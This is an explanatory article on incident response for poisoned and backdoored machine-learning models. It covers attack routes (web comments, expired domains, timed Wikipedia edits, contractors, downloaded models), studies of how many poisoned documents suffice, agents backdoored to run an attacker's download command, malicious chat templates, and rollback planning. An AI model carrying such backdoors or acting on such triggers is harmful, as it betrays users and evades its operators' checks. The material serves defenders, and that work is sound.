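# Incident response for machine-learning systems: containment, retraining and poisoning older than its detection

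## The standard phases of incident response and what a trained model changes

Incident response is an organisation's planned procedure for handling a security compromise of its computer systems. Staff prepare, detect the problem, stop the harm from spreading, remove the cause, restore service and review what happened. The definition of an incident in US federal law includes any event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system.

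The standard incident response procedure was developed for servers, user accounts and networks. Machine-learning models now do some of the work that ordinary programs used to do, such as sorting mail, reading images and answering customers. An attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data, without touching the server it runs on, and months may pass before anyone notices. Responders then have the same duties as after any break-in, but much less to work with than if a machine had been infected.

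### The phases and their history

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on incident response since 1991, and its main guide, SP 800-61, dates from 2004 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). In Revision 2, from 2012, NIST divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The SANS scheme, named after a security-training institute, has six: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned (Kral, 2012, *Incident Handler's Handbook*). The two schemes differ mainly in how they group the steps. NIST did put more emphasis on returning to earlier phases, because a team removing malware from one machine often finds signs of it on another and has to go back to detection.

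Containment means stopping further harm before removing the cause. A team might shut a system down, disconnect it or disable some of its functions. NIST advised organisations to choose a containment strategy in advance for each major type of incident, weighing the likely damage against the need to preserve evidence and keep services running. Kral divides the phase into quick isolation, a forensic copy of the affected disks, and a temporary repair that lets the business keep operating while the team builds clean systems.

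Eradication removes the cause of the incident by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the vulnerabilities that the attacker used. According to Kral, this generally means wiping the disk and installing a fresh image. Recovery returns the system to service, usually from a clean backup or a rebuild, and confirms that it works as intended. Responders then monitor the system more closely for a while in case the attacker comes back.

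Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) reorganized these phases in Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams have to share lessons while the incident is still going on. Revision 3 therefore spreads incident response over the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, continues throughout. Revision 3 also leaves out most of the step-by-step instruction, because techniques change too fast for a static document. Containment, eradication and recovery remain as activities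 within the new Functions, so the older terms are still handier for following an incident from start to finish.

The three schemes correspond roughly as follows. The matching of Functions to SANS phases comes from the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

| What the team does | NIST, Revision 2 | SANS phases | Revision 3 Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
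| Sets policy, trains people, keeps tools and backups ready | Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Notices the incident and works out its extent | Detection and analysis | Identification | Detect |
| Stops the harm and removes the cause | Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment; eradication | Respond |
| Returns systems to service | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recovery | Recover |
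| Reviews and improves | Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Identify (Improvement) |

### An ordinary case: rogue scripts on a web server

On 28 August 2009, attackers ran their own programs on the web servers of the Apache Software Foundation, which develops open-source software. The foundation published a full account that illustrates every phase of incident response.

The foundation had done its preparation long before the attack. It ran its websites from two locations, and its European server kept snapshots, which are frozen copies of the disk from earlier dates. Identification took about 45 minutes. The attackers started their programs at about 07:00, and the staff noticed processes that did not belong there at about 07:45 UTC, according to the foundation's first notice, which Help Net Security's *Apache.org compromised (updated)* quotes. For containment, the team decided within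 ten minutes to shut down every machine involved, and it pointed visitors to an untouched server with a short message about the outage.

Finding out how the attackers got in took longer. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *apache.org incident report for 8282009* (2009), they first took over an outside company's server that hosted a conference website. They then used the SSH key (a file that works as a login credential) of a backup account on that server to get into one of the foundation's own computers. They left scripts there, which a scheduled job copied to the public web server.

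During eradication, the team started the suspect machines one at a time, cut off from ordinary use, and searched them until it was confident that nothing of the attackers' remained. Recovery began while this search was still going on. The European server had received the scripts but never run them, so the team restored it from a snapshot taken the day before the scripts arrived and got the main websites back up. All services were running by 2 September.

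The lessons led to a new key for each machine, usable only for its own backup job, and a plan to switch off script execution on most of the sites, which had never needed it. The staff also proposed collecting logs centrally, because the attackers had deleted all but one of the log files on the conference server.

Some ordinary cases go more slowly. In a 2025 advisory, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described intruders who spent three weeks in a federal agency's network before anyone reacted. They exploited a flaw in publicly reachable mapping software 11 days after it was disclosed, and the agency missed an alert four days after the break-in. Investigators could still identify the flaw and date the entry to 11 July 2024, so a backup from before that date would predate the intrusion.

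### What a model is to a responder

A trained model consists of a fairly short program and a set of numbers called weights, which can run into the billions. The program combines an input with the weights to produce an output. Developers write the program, but training sets the weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. When a model has learned something harmful, the program may be working exactly as its developers intended. A responder who opens the file of weights finds only numbers, with no faulty line of code.

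Data poisoning is adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A simple spam filter, for example, might count how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 20 of 1,000 spam messages (2%), and an attacker sends 500 more spam messages that all contain the word. It now occurs in 520 of 1,500 (about 35%), and the filter begins to treat genuine invitations as suspect. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes an early research attack of this kind and real campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

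Poison that makes a model worse across the board usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. A backdoor is harder to see because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. In BadNets, which NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers in 2017 added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then put any image bearing the patch into it. Kral uses "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden way back into a server, whereas a backdoor in a model is learned behaviour and doesn't give anyone access to anything.

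The input that activates a backdoor is called the trigger. In BadNets the trigger was a patch, but it can also be a phrase in a text or a physical object. Other researchers poisoned face-recognition systems so that they misidentified people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training or release history. A company that saves its mail filter's weights on the first of every month can go back to March's filter if June's turns out to be faulty. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters, for example. Because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, a backdoor in them can carry over to the fine-tuned model. According to NIST, researchers have built backdoors specifically to survive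 the fine-tuning of a model's last few layers on clean data.

### What "cannot be patched" means

Security staff can patch nearly everything around a model's weights by replacing a faulty piece of software with a corrected one. They cannot patch the weights themselves, although they often hear that this limit applies to the whole model.

The web interface, login system and arithmetic libraries used to serve the model are ordinary software. If an attacker came in through one of them, its maintainers can fix it in the usual way. Operators can also change the model's inputs and outputs, for example by blocking messages that contain a known trigger phrase or rewriting the standing instructions that a language model receives before each user's request. These filters and instructions are text or code, so a prepared team can change them in minutes. But the behaviour remains in the weights, and a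 filter for one trigger phrase won't stop a trigger that nobody has found. CoSAI therefore puts stricter filters and a return to an earlier model under containment, and retraining under eradication and recovery.

Responders cannot locate a learned behaviour and replace it as they would a faulty function. If a program accepts expired passwords because one comparison is the wrong way round, a developer can correct it and be fairly sure that unrelated features such as invoicing still work. In a neural network, weights that contribute to the backdoor also contribute to correct answers, so changing them may disturb those answers too. Deleting the poisoned files from the training archive does not remove the backdoor either, because the model has already been trained and its weights stay as they are.

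A more basic obstacle is that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless the defender assumes something further about the attack, according to a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that NIST reports. A classifier learns "yellow square means speed limit" the same way it learns that a red octagon means stop. If the defender assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, a method from the same researchers can find the training examples behind it. But an attacker need not satisfy that assumption, and the method only identifies training data, so the defender still has to deal with the trained weights.

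A team can still change the weights. NIST lists pruning (cutting out parts of the network), fine-tuning and retraining as ways to clean a model once someone has detected a backdoor. Afterwards, the team has to test whether the behaviour is gone and what else the model has lost. NIST also cautions that most defences against backdoors were developed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

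The word-counting spam filter is an exception. It stores only a table of counts, so responders can subtract the 500 poison messages and get exactly the filter that would have existed without the attack, but only if they know which messages those were. Neural networks have no such table, so poison can't be subtracted from them this way.

### Four assumptions behind the phases

In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) classed data poisoning as a cybersecurity incident, separate from cases where an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, and asked whether existing guidance is sufficient for such attacks. The answer depends on the assumptions behind the standard phases. NIST's 2012 guide acknowledged that recovery from some incidents is impossible, giving the example of stolen data that the thief has already published. The usual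 sequence ends in a restored system only if four conditions hold, and all four held for Apache.

1. The attacker came in through access that the organisation can close. Eradication in the 2012 guide includes disabling breached accounts and fixing exploited vulnerabilities, and Apache replaced its keys. Someone who puts doctored text on a public website, where a company later collects it as training data, has used no account that the company could disable.

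2. The team can isolate the affected part at a bearable cost. Apache shut down its main web server because another machine could take over. A second machine running the same weights has the same backdoor, so the spare capacity that protects a business against a lost server does not protect it against a poisoned model. It needs something different that can do the model's work.

3. The team can find the malicious element and remove it. Responders look for files that should not be there or that have changed, and NIST recommended keeping cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of critical files, for the comparison. Poisoned weights pass this check. The organisation's own training run produced them, and the fingerprint on record is theirs.

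4. A clean copy exists from before the compromise. Apache needed a snapshot one day old, and the federal agency would have needed a backup from a little over three weeks back. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, which works when there are known signs to look for. Every checkpoint that a company saved after the poison entered training may contain the backdoor, and so may any model that it fine-tuned from one of them. How far back the company must go depends on when the poison arrived, a date that no login record need show.

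## How attackers compromise a model without stolen credentials

The attackers who got into Apache's servers needed a key, but someone who wants to change a model may only need to supply some of its training data, much of which developers collect from strangers. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from the public web. They then fine-tune it, partly on examples written by contractors, and some operators keep retraining it on users' ratings and complaints. Other companies skip the early stages and download a finished model. An outsider can attack a model through any of these sources.

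### Public web pages

Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion items a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Anyone whose page the archive crawls may get text into the training data of several models at once.

An attacker without a website can still plant text in training data by commenting on other people's articles. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in a training set. To avoid polluting real sites, they replaced existing comments on archived pages with their own text. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the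 quality filters that developers typically apply. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of all pages tried.

Posting comments is easy to automate, so an attacker can make up for the low success rate by trying many pages. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. Advertisements also place an outsider's text on other people's pages, but they were useless for this purpose because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

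### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker is much more likely to succeed with some datasets than with others. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

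In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

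Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article, and edit the article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. The researchers estimated that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, although bans and limits on editing would have reduced the number in practice. They made no edits themselves.

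Maintainers of six of the ten datasets now publish a hash for each image, and the most popular download tool can reject images that don't match. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress them. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or giving moderators time to correct a snapshot before its release.

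### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of pretraining had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This implies that larger models are harder to attack, because they are trained on more text and the attacker has to supply more poison to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights). They trained the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained every combination three times.

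Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured the effect with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled.

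With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about 420,000 out of 260 billion. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset, they made up 0.0035%, yet the effect was about the same. The effect therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

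The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They then continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly and unevenly. In one version it weakened faster than in another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. A company that keeps training its model on clean data may eventually remove the backdoor, but these results don't show how long that would take.

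The study tested only simple backdoors that were easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. The researchers placed the poison directly in the training set, so it skipped the filters that remove most of an attacker's comments. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. DFRLab overstates the result when it cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models, because making a model produce gibberish after an odd phrase is a much smaller change than making it state a false claim about a war as fact.

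Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the previously untested stages with a far more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison was mostly ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change, stating that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker can rewrite the script at any time.

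The most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in a genuine request at Anthropic. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. A trigger of rare characters, planted in material the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with the largest agent.

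Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that had sufficed for gibberish, and the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Their main dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker relying on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to create a backdoor that makes an agent run malicious commands. However, a 1.4% success rate can still be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

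It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded more often as models grew. Graf and colleagues, who used poison to make models favour one company over another, found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% at 709 million. The two teams tested different behaviours, model sizes and later training, and neither tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

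### Feedback, contractors and downloaded models

When a model learns from its users, dishonest users can influence what it learns. The mass mailings against Gmail's spam filter worked this way. Forms for disputing a decision carry a similar risk. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every month and treats any payment that the customer doesn't dispute as legitimate. A criminal group could open accounts, make hundreds of payments to a shop it owns and dispute none of them. The next version of the detector would learn to classify payments to that shop as legitimate, and the group could then charge stolen cards there.

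Malware detectors have a comparable weakness, because many learn from labels that antivirus products assign to files on public sites. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that an outsider could add small, harmless traces of known malware to legitimate Android apps, so that antivirus products labelled the apps as malicious. A detector trained on those labels learns the mistake, even though the attacker never directly accesses the detector or its training data.

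Contractors who write or grade training examples can poison a model using logins the company issued them. They can also do more with fewer examples, because fine-tuning datasets are small and strongly affect behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They note that the practical side of this route, such as how easily an attacker could get hired, has received less study than web poisoning.

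The last route is to publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for companies to download it. In July 2026, TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* reported a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour and for less than $100. A company that builds on a poisoned model could check every file it has trained on and find nothing wrong, because the poisoned examples were never in its own archive.

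### Attacks in the wild

Almost everything above comes from researchers who poisoned their own models or simulated an attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. Real cases exist, but most are messier than the experiments, and few come with proof that a model's weights changed as the attacker intended.

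The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. Tay was also meant to learn from conversation, so people often cite it as an early poisoning attack. Outsiders clearly misused the system through its public interface, but it is less clear that they altered its training.

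A case from 2020 is closer to deliberate data poisoning. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which antivirus products flag it. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the original write-up, records that several antivirus vendors labelled the variants as ransomware even though most of them wouldn't run. This is good evidence that the labels were corrupted. The write-up concludes that the files poisoned the datasets behind the vendors' models, but it doesn't measure the effect on any of those models.

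The best-documented recent case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from their training data. Few people read the articles, and researchers who have followed the network think the articles are meant mainly for AI systems. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later.

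It is unclear whether any model learned from those pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so inclusion there is evidently not enough for a model to memorize a page.

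The evidence that propaganda in general affects models is firmer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media shape what models write through the models' training data. But governments run such media mainly to influence people, so the effect on models is better described as a side effect than as an attack.

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it through a web search rather than learned it in training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and named himself the winner. Leading chatbots were repeating the story in less than 24 hours. That is too quick for a new round of training, so they had almost certainly found the page by searching the web. The distinction matters to a responder because blocking a website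 from search results takes minutes but doesn't remove anything from the model's weights.

A case from November 2026 shows why responders should check the whole model file before blaming the weights. Düzgün (2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*) scanned all 3.27 million public collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of them had a Windows program for remote control hidden at the end of the file. The attacker uploaded these two models and later rewrote their chat templates, the small scripts that format a conversation before the model reads it. The new templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program. The other three models had templates designed to make agents download and run a script.

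In all five, the harmful parts lay outside the weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild such a file without those parts and leave the weights unchanged, so staff could patch this compromise.

### What responders can and cannot shut off

Suppose a company discovers that its model has a backdoor from poisoned web pages. The team finds no intruder in the login records, because the company's own crawler fetched the pages on schedule and its own engineers started the training run. There is no compromised account to disable, and taking the training server offline would stop work without removing the cause, since the server worked as intended.

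The poisoned source may still be supplying data while the model is being replaced. If the crawler runs again, it will collect the same pages and perhaps new ones, and the replacement model will learn from them too. Some campaigns are designed to keep supplying bad data. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers promise a practically endless supply. Nobody yet knows whether it has damaged any model.

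The closest equivalent to disabling an account is to stop collecting from the source. What a team can close depends on the route, and in most cases something stays out of its reach:

| Route | What the team can close | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and comments | Collection from the sites involved | Copies of the text on other sites |
| Expired domains | Downloads from the domain, or any file that fails a hash check | Poisoned images in datasets that others built from the same list |
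| Timed Wikipedia edits | Use of the affected snapshot | Older copies of that snapshot in other datasets |
| Feedback and dispute forms | Automatic retraining on user feedback | Attackers who return with new accounts |
| Contractors | The contractor's login | Examples that the contractor has already submitted |
| Downloaded models | Further downloads of the model | Copies, and models that staff built from it |

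The Hugging Face case illustrates the last row. By 29 November the site had disabled all five collections, but anyone who had already downloaded a model still had it. One of the files was also still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where the page showed 173 downloads (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

All of this requires the team to know which source was responsible. When an attacker uses stolen credentials, responders can start by listing everything the account touched. A poisoned web page leaves no account to trace, so the team may have to work backwards from the model's behaviour to the data, possibly long after the page has changed or disappeared.

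Many attacks on AI systems still begin with conventional intrusions. Trend Micro, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, reports that attackers increasingly target the infrastructure around models as well as the models themselves. In the container registries it examined, which store packaged software ready to run, it found 1,453 AI models, many with exploitable vulnerabilities. If an intruder uses a stolen password to replace a model file in such a registry, the usual response works well. The team can revoke the password, check the logs for files the account changed, and restore the original after comparing its hash with the one on record.

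Even when an intruder used a stolen password, the response depends on what they changed. If they altered the training data and the company has since trained a new model on it, revoking the password blocks their access but doesn't remove the effects of the poisoned data from the model's weights. The team then has the same problem as if the data had come from a stranger's web page, except that it may be able to tell from the logs when the tampering began.

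## When the poisoning is older than its detection

Before restoring a saved copy, responders need to know when the compromise began. Poisoning may go unnoticed for months or years, and by then the organisation may have deleted every copy made before the attack.

### From planted data to detection

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants the data, a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model, and eventually someone notices the model's behaviour. Each of these steps can come long after the previous one.

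A poisoned web page may be online for years before a crawler copies it. Some developers then have another model rewrite the text, but this doesn't reliably remove poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroyed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Training and testing a large model add more months. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page for one of the company's language models, the training data ends in January 2026 and the model came out on 9 June, so even its newest text was at least 129 days old at release. Anthropic will not retire the model before 9 June 2027. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned it, but a backdoor in a model with these dates could stay in service for a year, and someone who found it at the end of that year would be looking for data collected at least 16 months earlier.

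Organisations usually find network intruders much sooner. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days between break-in and detection, up from 11, in the cases that Google's incident-response business Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean operatives working as IT staff. Even 122 days is shorter than the gap between Fable 5's newest data and its release, and customers had no chance to notice anything before the release.

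No comparable median exists for data poisoning. Calculating one would take many confirmed cases with known start and detection dates. Mandiant's figures rest on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in a single year, whereas the public record contains only a handful of real poisoning campaigns. Investigators would also have to agree on which date counts as the start, since planting, collection and release can be far apart. Any median would also leave out undetected attacks. The intrusion figures share this weakness to a lesser degree, because ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, while someone who has planted a backdoor usually gains by keeping quiet.

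### Why routine tests miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore any wrong guess in the question. Poisoned examples in the training data began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and taught the model to agree with the guess. A user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito is told Lima, but gets Quito if the question starts with that phrase.

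A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate close to 100%: the model does what the attacker intended on nearly every input containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as without the poison, so a tester would see a difference only by including the right phrase. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in the model's vocabulary of 49,152, which allows almost six billion billion sequences of that length.

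The pattern holds for larger models and other backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with versions trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But the score fell with some backdoors and rose with others, so a team would need a clean version for comparison, which the researchers assume defenders don't have.

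A trigger can be a condition rather than a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it may depend on the date, the language, permission to use a certain tool or several turns of conversation. Standard tests mostly sample common tasks, and a test environment may not reproduce these conditions.

### A bank with six stored versions

Suppose the bank in the earlier fraud example retrains its model on the first of each month, using the previous twelve months of labelled payments, and keeps the last six versions. The criminals start making undisputed payments to their own shop on 1 February, and the bank labels these payments as legitimate. The model trained on 1 February is clean because its data ends on 31 January. The March model is the first to learn from the false labels.

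The bank tests each new model on a sample of the same payments. This sample contains false labels too, so when a poisoned model approves a payment to the shop, the test counts that as correct. The bank notices nothing until 15 September, when it traces a series of stolen-card payments to the shop.

| Date | What happens | Versions in store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | False labels begin to arrive | September to February, all clean |
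| 1 March | The first poisoned model goes live | October to March, five of them clean |
| 1 July | Monthly retraining continues | February to July, only February's clean |
| 1 August | The bank deletes February's version | March to August, none clean |
| 15 September | The bank detects the attack | April to September, none clean |

The bank deleted its last clean version 45 days before it detected the attack. It would still have had that version if it had kept eight instead of six.

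Blocking the shop on 15 September stops new false labels, but seven and a half months of them remain in the archive. If the bank deletes nothing, every model up to the following 1 February will train on all of them. On 1 March the labels from the previous February drop out of the twelve-month window, and each later retraining drops another month. The model of 1 September still trains on payments from the first half of the previous September. The bank gets its first model trained without any false labels on 1 October, more than a year after detection. The attack might stop working earlier, once too few false labels remain, but the bank could not predict when.

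### How far back to go

The obvious response is a rollback, which replaces the model in service with an earlier version. That requires a clean baseline, a stored model or dataset from before the poisoning began. On the morning of 15 September, the bank knows that the current model is bad but doesn't yet know that the attack started on 1 February.

An older version is more likely to predate the attack, but it is also more out of date. If the February version had survived, its training data would have included none of the previous seven and a half months of fraud, and criminals using newer methods would have got past it more often. How much this matters depends on the model's job. A model that reads road signs goes out of date slowly because the signs seldom change. A language model from last year still writes good letters but lacks information about recent events.

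An organisation can keep just some of its old versions. If the bank had kept one version from each quarter for three years, as well as the latest six, it would still have had a clean January model in September. Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete models, since a model with 13 billion parameters takes up only 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) asserts that model weights, unlike an AI agent's stored memory, cannot be rolled back to a clean state. That is true for the bank, but not for an organisation that has kept a clean version. The paper also recommends signing and recording weights and training data so that a company can verify which version it is running. But a valid signature on February's file, like a matching hash, wouldn't show that the training data had been clean.

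Labels on stored models can also be wrong. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published many checkpoints from each training run. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a check that hashed every checkpoint and required the hashes within a series to differ. The check failed for the 2.8-billion-parameter model because files with different labels contained identical weights. A team that relied on such labels during a rollback could restore the same weights it was trying to replace. Comparing hashes takes little time and is better done before an incident.

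### Logs, datasets and pages that no longer exist

Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, losing records that would help them date an attack. Kutscher warns that 90 days is too short for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. By the time investigators arrive, the logs from the break-in are gone. In the bank's case, 90 days of logs on 15 September would reach back only to 17 June, four and a half months after the first false label.

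If the bank no longer has the February model, it could train it again from stored data. It would need the payment records that model learned from, the oldest of which date from 19 and a half months before detection. If the bank discards records after twelve months, it will have only four and a half months of data from before the attack. Privacy law may limit how long it can keep customers' records.

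For models trained on web data, the original text or images may no longer exist. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, warns that if a developer kept only a list of addresses, the content behind them may have changed without anyone noticing. A team that downloads the dataset again may find harmless images where the poison used to be, or poison that an attacker added after the model was trained. A timed Wikipedia edit is even harder to find, because the current article may look normal.

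Developers who keep their own copy of the data they collected avoid this problem. Those who used Common Crawl can also return to its dated releases.

### Models with a history the user cannot see

A company that uses a supplier's model has even less information. It may know when the training data ends and when the model came out, but usually not which pages the supplier collected. If the company downloaded a base model in January and fine-tuned it every month afterwards, its records go back only to January. A backdoor in the base model would be older than all of them, and every fine-tuned version in the company's archive could contain it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that users may have no known-clean checkpoint to compare with, even when the weights are public.

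Customers who reach a model over the internet don't have the weights, so the supplier decides how far back they can go. OpenAI marks its models as active, deprecated or shut down, and a model that has been shut down accepts no more requests through the standard service. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the image model gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December. A customer who found a problem in the newer model after that date could not go back to the old one. An older model from the same supplier might not help either, since the supplier may have trained both on the same poisoned pages.

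### Testing stored versions with a known trigger

Once a team knows the trigger, it can narrow down when the attack began by testing its stored model versions from oldest to newest. The team adds the trigger to a few hundred ordinary inputs and records each version's attack success rate on them. The attack took effect between the last version with a low rate and the first with a high one.

If the bank had kept all its models, it would have found that February's treated payments to the shop like any others and March's approved them. It could then have concluded that the labels that caused the change arrived in February. It kept only six versions, all of them poisoned, so it can tell that some of the false labels arrived before 1 April, but not how long before.

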